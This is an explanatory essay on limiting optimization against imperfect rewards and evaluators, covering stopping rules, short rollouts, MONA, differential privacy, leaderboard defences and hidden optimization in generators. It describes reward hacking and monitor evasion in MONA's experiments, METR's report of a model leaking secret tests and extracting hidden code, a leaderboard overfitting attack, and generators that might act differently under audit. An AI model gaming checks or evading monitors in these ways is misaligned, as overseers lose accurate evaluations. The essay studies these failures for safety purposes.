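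We can picture each policy as a point and each reward function as an arrow. A policy earns more reward the further its point lies in the arrow's direction. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow, measured within the space the polytope occupies, shows how much the two rewards disagree. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

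Training that starts inside the polytope and raises the proxy as fast as possible moves straight along the proxy's arrow. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

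For example, suppose the polytope is a flat shape on a map. The proxy's arrow points east, the true reward's arrow points 50 degrees north of east, and both have length one. Each unit moved east adds 1 to the proxy reward and 0.64 to the true reward. The path then meets a wall and turns to 60 degrees south of east. Each further unit adds 0.5 to the proxy reward but subtracts 0.34 from the true reward.

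If the true arrow had pointed 50 degrees south of east, each unit along the same wall would have added 0.98 to the true reward. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so nobody can locate the turning point from the proxy score alone. The score rises more slowly after the turn, but it does so in both cases.

A developer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop in time. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow, its direction is at most φ + θ from the true arrow, and the true reward can't fall while that sum is 90 degrees or less. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is the length of its arrow times cos φ. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

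proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

In the example, the threshold is sin 50°, or 0.77, so the rule stops training at the wall, where the gain drops to 0.5. If the developer knew that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be sin 20°, or 0.34, and training could continue.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent, so once it falls below the threshold, it stays there. Stopping at that point gives the best worst-case result of any policy on the path, where the worst case is taken over all true rewards of a given size whose angle to the proxy is at most θ.

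"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" tested this on small artificial worlds, including grids, a grid with a cliff, and worlds with random connections. Each set of proxies blended the true reward with a second random reward, so that the angle between the proxy and the true reward varied. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, stronger optimization raised the true reward and then lowered it. With the stopping rule, the true reward never fell.

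The rule also gave up a lot of reward. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in the random worlds, where half the runs lost almost nothing, to 44 percent in the cliff world. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most would still be rising. Losses were smaller at small angles.

In these experiments the researchers knew both rewards and could calculate the angle. A developer who sets θ too low may lose as much as without the rule, while setting it too high only stops training sooner. In a large environment the developer also has to estimate occupancy measures from sample runs, and these estimates are noisy and take a lot of computing. Karwowski and colleagues suggest consulting an expert when training stops, correcting the proxy and resuming with a smaller θ. They prove that this procedure eventually finds the best policy if the corrections bring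 θ down to zero.

### Finding the stopping point in practice

Developers rarely know the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the right amount of constraint both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, but someone still has to find that amount. In practice, developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and score them with an evaluator that was not used in training. They may also stop when the KL divergence from the original model reaches a set limit.

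A held-out evaluator can show the turning point, but not with a small sample. Distinguishing a checkpoint that is 80 percent accurate from one that is 78 percent accurate takes about 3,200 checked answers for each, if a difference of two standard errors is enough. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also brings back the optimizer's curse. If 20 checkpoints are all 80 percent accurate and the developer checks 400 separate answers from each, the highest-scoring one will appear to be about 84 percent accurate.

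The held-out score must also measure what the system will be used for. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the lowest next-step prediction error on held-out data, the usual test of a world model, was the worst of the three at planning over long distances. A more accurate model may give the planner sharper differences in predicted cost, so that the planner commits to near-maximal actions. The versions also differed in how much recent history they used, which could also explain the result, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

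Checks on the optimizer's own output, like the one Bakshi and Bose used to limit their planner's search, are more informative. If a developer has true scores for some answers, HedgeTune can calculate the stopping point directly.

A divergence budget needs no true scores during training and is easier to compare between runs than a step count. Aouad and colleagues' budget rule suggests how to raise it as preference data accumulate. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that distance from the original model isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is, how surprising it is, or how hard it is to supervise. They add that developers can't easily judge how strict the limit should be if they can't detect reward hacking when it happens.

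### Short simulated rollouts

Some systems learn by practicing inside a learned world model. Each simulated step starts from the model's prediction of the previous one, so errors build up over a long simulation, or rollout. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) studied how long rollouts should be.

"When to Trust Your Model: Model-Based Policy Optimization" first proves that a policy's real total reward is at least its simulated total minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward counts 1 percent less for each step of delay, and the horizon is about 100 steps. If the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 1 percentage point, the penalty is 198 times the largest reward per step, even if the policy hasn't changed since the system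 collected its data. The guarantee is then useless, because no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward.

Their alternative is to start each rollout from a situation that the system really encountered, simulate only k steps with the current policy, and train on the result. Let ε_π measure how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m the model's error under the current policy. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for this method simplifies to

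γ^k · ε_π/(1−γ)² + k · ε_m/(1−γ).

As rollouts get longer, the first term shrinks because more of the simulated data comes from the current policy, and the second grows because the model's errors accumulate. Simulating one step instead of none changes the penalty by (ε_m − ε_π)/(1−γ), so simulation helps only if the model's error, ε_m, is smaller than the change in the policy, ε_π. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

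An earlier version of the bound assumes that the model's error rises by 2ε_π as the policy moves away from the data, so the error always exceeds ε_π and the best rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues measured the error instead and found that it rose more slowly when the model had more training data, which can justify short rollouts. Their method used several networks and picked one at random for each prediction, to average over model errors. They report that it needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually performed as well as the best model-free methods.

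This method is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends short rollouts from recorded situations. It notes that training often uses 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, and that the real steps guard against model bias. Other methods replaced the fixed rollout length with a variable one. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the planning horizon for each situation according to how much error the model is expected to accumulate around it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts to the model's uncertainty, which helps only where that uncertainty reflects the model's actual errors.

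The same problem arises when engineers improve a design using only old test results. Suppose an alloy's strength is 10x − x², where x is the amount of an additive, and the engineers have tested evenly spread amounts from 0 to 3. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 7 per unit of additive. A program that starts from the strongest tested alloy, at x = 3, and adds 0.5 at each step gets a higher prediction every time. The real strength rises from 21 to 25 in four steps, then falls to 21 after eight and to zero after fourteen, where the line predicts 71.5. The engineers can fix the number of steps in advance, or lower the predictions for designs unlike the tested ones, as Yu and colleagues did for unusual answers. They can't tell from the old tests alone that four steps is best.

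### Planning over a shorter horizon

A planner can also look less far ahead than the task requires. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that when a planner estimates its model from data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning with the true horizon, even when both policies are evaluated over the true horizon.

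They explain this by the number of policies the planner could end up with. If γ is zero, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation. If it knows the rewards, mistakes about where actions lead can't change that choice, so only one policy is possible. As γ rises, the choice depends more on the model's predictions, and more policies come out best under some set of predictions. Random errors in the data then have more chances to make a bad policy look best, as they do when a system tests more candidates.

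A planner that looks less far ahead ignores later rewards. If each step gives at most 1 point, a planner with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 counts at most 10 points in total, while one with γ = 0.99 counts up to 100, so the first can overlook up to 90 points. A short horizon is still best when there is little data, because errors in the model then matter more than the ignored rewards, but a long one is best when there is plenty.

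*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested this on randomly generated worlds. Each dataset held 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, and the test used 1,000 datasets for each number of runs. Intermediate values of γ did best, and the best value rose with the number of runs. *POMRL* (2022) found the same pattern with 5 to 50 samples per task.

Planners that use modern learned models look only a few steps ahead and make a new plan after every real observation. *HaM-World* (2026) estimates that they rely on predictions about 3 to 12 steps ahead. Lengthening HaM-World's own planning horizon without retraining the model did not consistently improve results, and it made planning slower.

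These results concern chance errors, which shrink as data accumulate. More data of the same kind will not correct an error that every recording shares, such as the pallet missing from the warehouse map, and such an error can affect even a short plan. When the reward itself is wrong, the evidence that short horizons help is weaker. Karwowski and colleagues found smaller falls in true reward at lower values of γ, but the correlation was only 0.07.

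### Training one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a one-step limit to errors in the reward. They target reward hacking that takes several steps, such as an agent weakening a test and then passing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the first step because of the reward it leads to later. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each action only on the reward for that step. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what actually follows.

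They tested MONA in three artificial settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and a second model scored them for correctness but not for how much they covered. The first model then wrote code and earned a reward for each test it passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA the measured reward was lower, and the code did better on the hidden tests.
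- **Judging loan applications.** A model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. In the invented data, the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and matched their finances 70 percent of the time. A model that used only the finances could earn 0.4 points on average. Ordinary training produced a model that earned more by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which the monitor didn't catch. When the researchers switched the nationalities, that model's reward fell sharply. The MONA model earned about 0.4, and the switch made no difference.
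- **Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The one-step agent with accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended.

A fourth setting, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because the agents never settled on collusion under ordinary training. In the programming test, the researchers had also told the model to write bad code, since it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

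The approval has to be based on someone's prediction of what will follow, not on the outcome. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The summaries again signaled nationality through their tone, and the fixed model responded to it. In the camera setting, noisy approval made the agent worse at its task unless it could plan further ahead, and planning further ahead made it more likely to block the camera.

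An agent trained with MONA misses strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, against the champion Lee Sedol, which leading players thought was a blunder until the game was over. They prove that if the overseer's approval equals the long-term value of following an expert from that point on, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought monitoring and fixing the reward were enough for those systems.

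The method also doesn't prevent reward hacks that fit within one step. In the programming test, the model could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The developer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but a very capable system may be able to do serious harm even in a short step.

### A limit on one optimizer

A limit on steps restricts one procedure, but the system may still optimize in another way. Janner and colleagues' method uses short rollouts, but the learner that trains on them still estimates rewards over the whole task, and errors in those estimates can spread through many short rollouts. Limiting rollout length therefore limits how far the model's prediction errors build up, but the policy still optimizes for long-term reward.

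A policy trained on one step at a time may also learn to plan. Language models, for example, are trained only to predict the next word but write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that although MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks, a model might still attempt them, for instance because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training. They also show that adjusting the planning horizon isn't a reliable way to control results. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

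The MONA paper provides some evidence that removing the incentive matters by itself. In the camera setting, MONA training started with a small network that already blocked the camera every time. The network stopped blocking it after about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. That was the best of three runs, though the others were similar. This is weak evidence about a large model that can plan within a single step, because the small network had no such ability to unlearn.

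The objection is weaker against limits on the result of optimization. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues compares each policy with the previous one, so it applies to any training method that produces a series of policies, no matter how large its steps. A cap on candidates holds no matter how the system picks among the N draws. If the program that generates the candidates has been optimized against the evaluator, an audit of its output will reflect that, provided the program behaves the same way in the audit as in use. But the audit covers only the version that produced the samples, so after further training the developer would need another 3 million clean samples to justify the same cap.

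## Noise, differential privacy and limits on queries to a trusted model

A developer often checks every new version of a system with the same trusted evaluator, such as a fixed set of test questions. The first score is a fair estimate, but later scores become less reliable if the developer, or a training program, uses earlier ones to decide what to try next. Statisticians call checks chosen this way adaptive queries. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) explains that traditional statistical theory assumes people choose an analysis without looking at the data. Its guarantees no longer hold when the choice depends on earlier results. Newer work controls the resulting bias by limiting how much information the earlier answers reveal.

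### A high score from random guesses

In a machine learning competition, teams submit predictions for test questions whose answers the organizers keep secret, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises the score without learning anything about the subject. It would work even on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions whose right answers are coin flips.

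1. The attacker submits 1,000 random lists of answers.
2. The attacker keeps the lists that score at least 50 percent, which is about half of them.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the lists kept, and submits the result.

The scores of random lists have a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points, so the lists that are kept average about 50.6 percent. Each kept list is therefore right slightly more often than chance on any given question, and a majority vote of about 500 of them is right 61 percent of the time. On new questions, the same method would still be right half the time.

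The best single list out of the 1,000 would score only about 52.6 percent. With k submissions and n questions, the false gain from picking the best list grows roughly as √(log k / n), while the false gain from combining lists grows as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 secret labels. The final list's leaderboard score was strongly inflated, but its score on 8,000 other labels stayed close to chance. Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack unless the rounding is coarse. Their theorem still applies when each answer is off by up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here.

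Ordinary search can work in a similar way. In the door task, the planner queried the neural network 18,000 times over 60 rounds, using earlier outputs to choose later queries.

### Noise and differential privacy

Suppose the leaderboard adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 points to each score. This is five times the natural variation among random lists, so a reported score above 50 percent is only weak evidence that a list is above average. After 1,000 submissions, the attacker's final list gets about 52 percent of the secret labels right instead of 61. Getting back to 61 percent would take about 27 times as many submissions. Honest teams' scores are also typically off by several points because of the noise.

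Differential privacy is a precise way to say how much noise is enough. Computer scientists developed it to publish statistics about a database without exposing any person in it. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one record in the data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε:

P(output | data) ≤ e^ε · P(output | data with one record replaced).

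For example, an evaluator might report the share of n test questions that a system gets right. Replacing one question changes this share by at most 1/n. The evaluator adds noise to the share, drawn from a Laplace distribution whose density falls by a factor of e for every distance b from the center. A shift of 1/n changes the density by at most a factor of exp(1/(nb)), so ε = 1/(nb). With 10,000 questions and b equal to one percentage point, ε is 0.01.

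An analysis that barely depends on any one record can't overfit the data much. If a differentially private analysis produces a classifier, replacing one record in its data with a new one from the same source would change the probability of getting any given classifier by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is small. The classifier's chance of being right on a record the analysis used is therefore at most e^ε times its chance of being right on a new record. With an ε of 0.01, a classifier that is right on half of new records would be right, on average, on at most 50.5 percent of the records the analysis used. A procedure that memorized its data would have a much larger ε.

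The link between privacy and overfitting comes from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a follow-up by the same researchers, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, also bounds the chance of a large error in a single analysis. With 10,000 independent records and a privacy parameter ε of 0.03, the chance that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by 3 points or more is at most 0.04 percent.

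Any calculation on a private answer is also private, provided it doesn't use the data again. The guarantee therefore holds however cleverly a developer or program chooses the next question. But each new answer uses the data again, so the privacy losses add up.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues used differential privacy to design Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets people reuse a holdout set (data reserved for checking results). Developers can examine the training set freely but can access the holdout set only through the algorithm.

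1. The developer submits something to check, such as a classifier.
2. The algorithm computes the average score on the training set and on the holdout set. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
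4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout score with fresh noise, and deducts one from a budget of corrections.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Most checks reveal almost nothing about the holdout set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with its size n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n².

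The theorem's constants are very large. For 10,000 questions, 100 corrections, and answers within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, its formula requires more than 800 million records. About 2,600 would be enough if the developer chose all the questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's parameter values are not meant for direct use, and they used weaker settings in their experiments.

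One experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout set was over 63 percent, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the true value. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real relation to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

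### Counting the bits in the answers

Limiting the length of the answers also works, without any noise. Suppose an evaluator's answers to a series of questions total b bits. There are then at most 2^b different series of answers, and each leads the developer to a particular final choice. If each of these choices, fixed in advance, has at most a probability p of a bad outcome, the chance that any of them turns out badly is at most

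2^b · p.

Twenty pass-or-fail answers can multiply the chance of a bad outcome by at most 2²⁰, or about a million. If that chance was one in a billion for any choice fixed in advance, it rises to at most about 0.1 percent. Dwork and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the distribution of the data.

Under the bound, a developer with 4,000 independent test questions can get 23 pass-or-fail answers and still have a 95 percent chance that the final system's measured accuracy is within 5 points of the truth. Ten times as many questions allow about 280 answers. The attacker on the leaderboard used only one bit from each score, whether it was at least 50 percent, but a thousand such bits is far more than the bound allows for 4,000 questions.

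The number of possible series of answers matters more than the number of answers. If a system tries up to 1,000 plans and stops at the first one that passes, only 1,001 different series are possible, so the factor is 1,001 instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This is almost the same as the limit for choosing among 1,000 independent draws.

Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm gives yes-or-no answers and stops after a fixed number of failed checks. If it allows 1,000 checks and three failures, there are about 167 million possible series of answers, or about 27 bits of information. The developer has to choose checks that rarely fail, because each failure reveals much more than a success.

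### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, an algorithm for leaderboards. It stores the best score so far and uses a step size, such as 5 points. When a new submission beats the best score by more than the step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the team can't tell whether the submission was nearly as good or much worse.

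Scores lie between 0 and 100 percent, so with a step of 5 points the Ladder's record can improve only about 20 times. A list of when the record changed, and to what, describes everything the Ladder has published. By Blum and Hardt's count, this list takes about 360 bits for a thousand submissions and 580 for a million. An exact score on 4,000 questions takes 12 bits, so exact scores for a thousand submissions would take 12,000 bits.

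With a suitable step size, the error in the published record is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test questions. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if the teams choose all their submissions in advance. A good step size is hard to pick in practice, so Blum and Hardt also propose a version that requires each improvement to exceed its own standard error. In their test with 4,000 labels, this version resisted the attack even after they adapted the attack to it.

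According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs about a million test records to guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, and competitions would often do better to use that many records for training. The same paper notes that the Ladder may work better than its guarantee, since nobody had found an attack that reaches the limit. The Ladder fails, however, if a team can open many accounts, because each new account has no earlier score and gets a fresh one.

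Each improvement on the Ladder also reveals a score that an attacker can use. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that tracks which feature caused the last increase in the best score. The researchers tested it on shuffled labels, which no feature could predict. All ten features that the attack picked were associated with the leaderboard's labels by chance, and a model built on them could strongly overfit.

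### Information and average bias

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure how much a choice depends on the random errors in the estimates. They call this quantity information usage. It is the mutual information I, in nats, between the errors and the choice, and it is zero when the two are independent. If each estimate has errors no more spread out than a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average bias of the chosen estimate is at most

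σ√(2I).

This resembles the earlier KL bound but uses information instead of divergence. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root dependence on KL divergence in reward optimization to this analysis.

Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good options uses log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of information, so the bias is at most 3.7σ. Picking at random from the top ten instead uses log 100, or 4.6 nats, which lowers the limit to 3.0σ. If one option is clearly better than the rest, the errors hardly affect the choice, which then uses almost no information, so the optimizer's curse is mild.

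Russo and Zou also simulated exponential tilting, the soft selection rule from an earlier section, known in differential privacy as the exponential mechanism. They mixed 1,000 real effects with 100,000 false ones and selected 100. When the real effects were strong, soft selection found them as reliably as picking the top 100, with much less bias. When they were moderate, it still had less bias but picked more false effects.

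Like a KL limit, a limit on mutual information doesn't rule out rare disasters. Dwork and colleagues therefore define max-information, which measures the largest probability ratio instead of the average. Five bits of max-information can make an event at most 32 times more likely, while five bits of mutual information can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to as much as 8 percent.

### How many questions a sample can support

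Noise reduces the information in each answer. In Russo and Zou's model with bell-curve errors, the evaluator adds more noise to later answers, and the typical error after k adaptive questions about n records is of the order of σk^(1/4)/√n. Without noise, it can reach the order of σ√(k/n). With 10,000 records and 10,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, the typical error is 0.1σ with noise and can reach σ without it.

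The table gives the approximate number of questions that n records can answer accurately.

| How the developer asks and the evaluator answers | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| All questions fixed in advance, exact answers | Exponential in n |
| Adaptive questions, exact answers | About n |
| Adaptive questions, answers with noise | About n² |
| Adaptive questions, answers from an algorithm with unlimited computing time | Nearly exponential in n |

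The last row comes from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of possible distinct records, which doubles with each added yes-or-no attribute, so it is impractical for records with many attributes.

Hardt and Ullman showed that no efficient algorithm can use n samples to answer about n³ adaptive questions accurately in every case. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to about n², which matches the number that can be answered accurately by adding noise. Their proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

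The proof describes an adversary who knows the true distribution and wants to learn which n records the evaluator holds. The adversary encrypts each question so that the evaluator can compute its value only on its own records. The answers therefore contain traces of those records. The adversary uses these traces to identify the records, much as a television company can identify subscribers who leak a series by putting a different watermark in each subscriber's copy of each episode. It then asks a question on which these records are not representative, and the evaluator answers wrongly.

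Steinke and Ullman show that the limit holds even with unlimited computing power if each record has about n² attributes, where n is the number of records in the sample. If n is much larger than the number of possible records, however, the sample closely matches the true distribution and the evaluator can answer any question accurately.

The result applies to the worst possible questioner, and few developers know the true distribution or want misleading scores from their own test set. It also assumes that the evaluator must answer every question. The Ladder avoids the limit because it gives a score only when a submission beats the previous best.

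### A real leaderboard

Blum and Hardt also examined a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs. They had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. Kaggle used 3,600 test records for the public leaderboard and kept 8,400 for the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt found little overfitting. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public records than on the private ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would cause. The difference was within the variation they saw when they split the private records at random. When they recomputed the rankings with the Ladder, only a few places in the top ten changed, and those changes were not statistically significant.

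One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that teams are in effect following the Ladder's rule if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new submission is well ahead of their previous best. The teams also averaged only about nine submissions each, far too few for an attack like the one with random lists. Kaggle limits how often teams may submit. Participants in other competitions have complained on its forums that public scores were inflated.

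One competition can't show how common the problem is, and it is a poor guide to automated search. People submit a handful of ideas that they have other reasons to believe in, while a planner or a training program can make thousands of queries an hour and build on every small gain.

### Errors that noise doesn't remove

These theorems concern errors from finite sampling. They guarantee that the score on the test records stays close to the average over the source of those records. They apply to a developer who picks among versions of a model using a few thousand test questions drawn from real use, but they don't help if the source itself is wrong.

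Suppose a warehouse simulator's map lacks a pallet, so the simulator overrates the route through it by 5 points. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to the scores still leaves that route ahead of equally good ones nearly every time. Noise large enough to hide the 5-point error also hides 5-point differences between good and bad routes. If the simulator draws new noise for each query, a planner can remove most of it by scoring the same route 100 times and averaging the results. Drawing the noise once for each route prevents this, but choosing the route with the highest noisy score is then a form of soft selection.

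Thresholdout would also miss the pallet, because it detects a problem only when the training and holdout scores differ. If both scores come from simulators whose shared map omits the pallet, the scores for the route through it will match. The algorithm then returns the training score and deducts nothing from its budget.

The bound on the number of bits still applies to a biased simulator, because it doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Suppose the developer doesn't know where the flaws are, and any plan chosen in advance has at most a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting one. After ten pass-or-fail answers from the simulator, the chance is at most about 0.1 percent. After twenty, the bound exceeds one, so it guarantees nothing. A developer can reduce the number of possible answer sequences by rationing the answers, making them coarser or ending the session at the first pass.

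This protection depends on the system having no more information about the flaws than the developer assumed. If a planner can read the simulator's code, it may find the missing pallet without making any queries. A model already trained on millions of the simulator's scores may have learned where the simulator's errors are, so the developer would have to count those scores as well as the ten later answers.

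## Hidden optimization in the system that proposes candidates

Most of the limits described so far start from a trusted base distribution and measure how much selection is applied to it. In practice, the candidates come from a generator, such as a trained language model or a robot policy. If a developer has trained the generator on the evaluator's scores, or if the generator searches internally before proposing candidates, much of the optimization happens before selection begins and is left out of the measurement.

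### The generator's ratio and the selection ratio

As before, P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of candidate x under the trusted base and after selection. Let G(x) be the probability that the generator proposes it. Then

Q(x)/P(x) = G(x)/P(x) × Q(x)/G(x).

The total density ratio is the generator's ratio times the selection ratio. Best-of-N keeps the selection ratio at or below N, so if the generator makes no candidate more than m times as likely as the base does, the total is at most m × N. If m is unknown, a cap on N does not limit the total, even when N is one.

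Suppose a developer trains the warehouse's route generator on the simulator's scores until it proposes the route through the pallet one time in ten, up from one in a thousand. The best of ten proposals then goes through the pallet 65 percent of the time. A developer who assumes the old base rate would expect about 1 percent. Training made each proposal 100 times more likely to be that route, while the visible step of picking the best of ten made the route only another 6.5 times more likely.

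Adding the KL divergences of the two stages can also underestimate the total divergence from the base. If we look only at whether the robot hits the pallet, training moves the generator 0.37 nats from the base and selection adds 0.89, but the final choice is 3.85 nats from the base. Selection favors the same route that training had made more likely, so the average of log(G/P) is much higher over the system's choices than over the generator's proposals.

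A single draw from a trained generator can reflect more optimization than a wide search with an untrained one. If the untrained generator's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the best of a thousand draws averages 3.24. Training equivalent to exponential tilting with β = 6 moves the whole curve up by six, so one draw from the trained generator averages 6, about as much as the best of 600 million untrained draws. The trained generator's KL divergence from the untrained one is 18 nats, compared with 5.91 for the best of a thousand, even though only one candidate is drawn.

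### Training that has absorbed earlier search

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) distinguishes two ways to optimize. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each problem it is given, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many solved problems to go straight from a new problem to an answer. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many answers that each take little computation.

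According to the *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, amortized methods can solve problems many orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh each time. The computing time a system spends on a decision is therefore a poor guide to how much optimization went into it. For example, the models Gao and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning were overoptimized without any best-of-N selection.

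The generator's ratio can't be calculated from the training settings either. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues treat policies trained under a KL penalty as amortized optimizers, and note that a network mapping situations directly to actions can fall short of the best policy. Its outputs may therefore differ substantially from the exact tilt the penalty implies.

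Many systems combine both kinds of optimization. Millidge describes planners, such as the game-playing programs AlphaGo and EfficientZero, that start their search from a trained policy's suggestions. This is harmless in Go, where the rules determine exactly who has won. If the evaluator is flawed, the planner may start from candidates that the evaluator already overrated during training.

### Search within a single run

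Language models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In that reasoning, a model can draft a plan, find a fault and try again, but the evaluator receives only the final version. Millidge already regarded this kind of reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization.

Suppose a programming assistant writes 200 drafts in one run, tries each on the visible tests, and submits one. If a developer takes the best of five such runs, the search covers up to 1,000 programs. Even that number doesn't bound the density ratio, because the assistant revises its program after seeing each draft fail, so the drafts aren't draws from a fixed base distribution.

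In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made a measurement that shows how much such behavior can matter. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks and measured how consistently the model finished each one, without picking the best of many attempts.

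METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in the model it tested than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

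| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and counting those runs as failures corrects only for the cheating that METR detected. The estimates don't show how much of the cheating came from training and how much from search within the run. METR believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

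### Generators with aims of their own

A generator might also favor some candidates for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's scores. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) used the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. That objective may differ from the one the developers trained it on.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with an agent that wants to save the world and creates a second agent just to make money. The second agent may suggest plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. They argue that any search over a space rich enough to contain agents could accidentally produce such an agent, and that it would have an incentive to look aligned.

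A generator with a hidden aim can defeat limits on selection without raising the proxy score. If every candidate it proposes serves that aim, then best-of-N, soft selection and a quantilizer that samples from the generator will all choose a plan that serves it. The generator might also propose ordinary plans during an audit and different ones in use, in which case a million clean audit samples would be no evidence of safety.

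It is unclear how likely training is to produce a generator of this kind. Millidge argued in 2022 that powerful optimizers were hard to build inside a network with current designs, because a network passes its input through a fixed number of steps and has no loops for repeated search. But a model that reads its own reasoning before writing more has a loop, so his argument is weaker for long reasoning runs.

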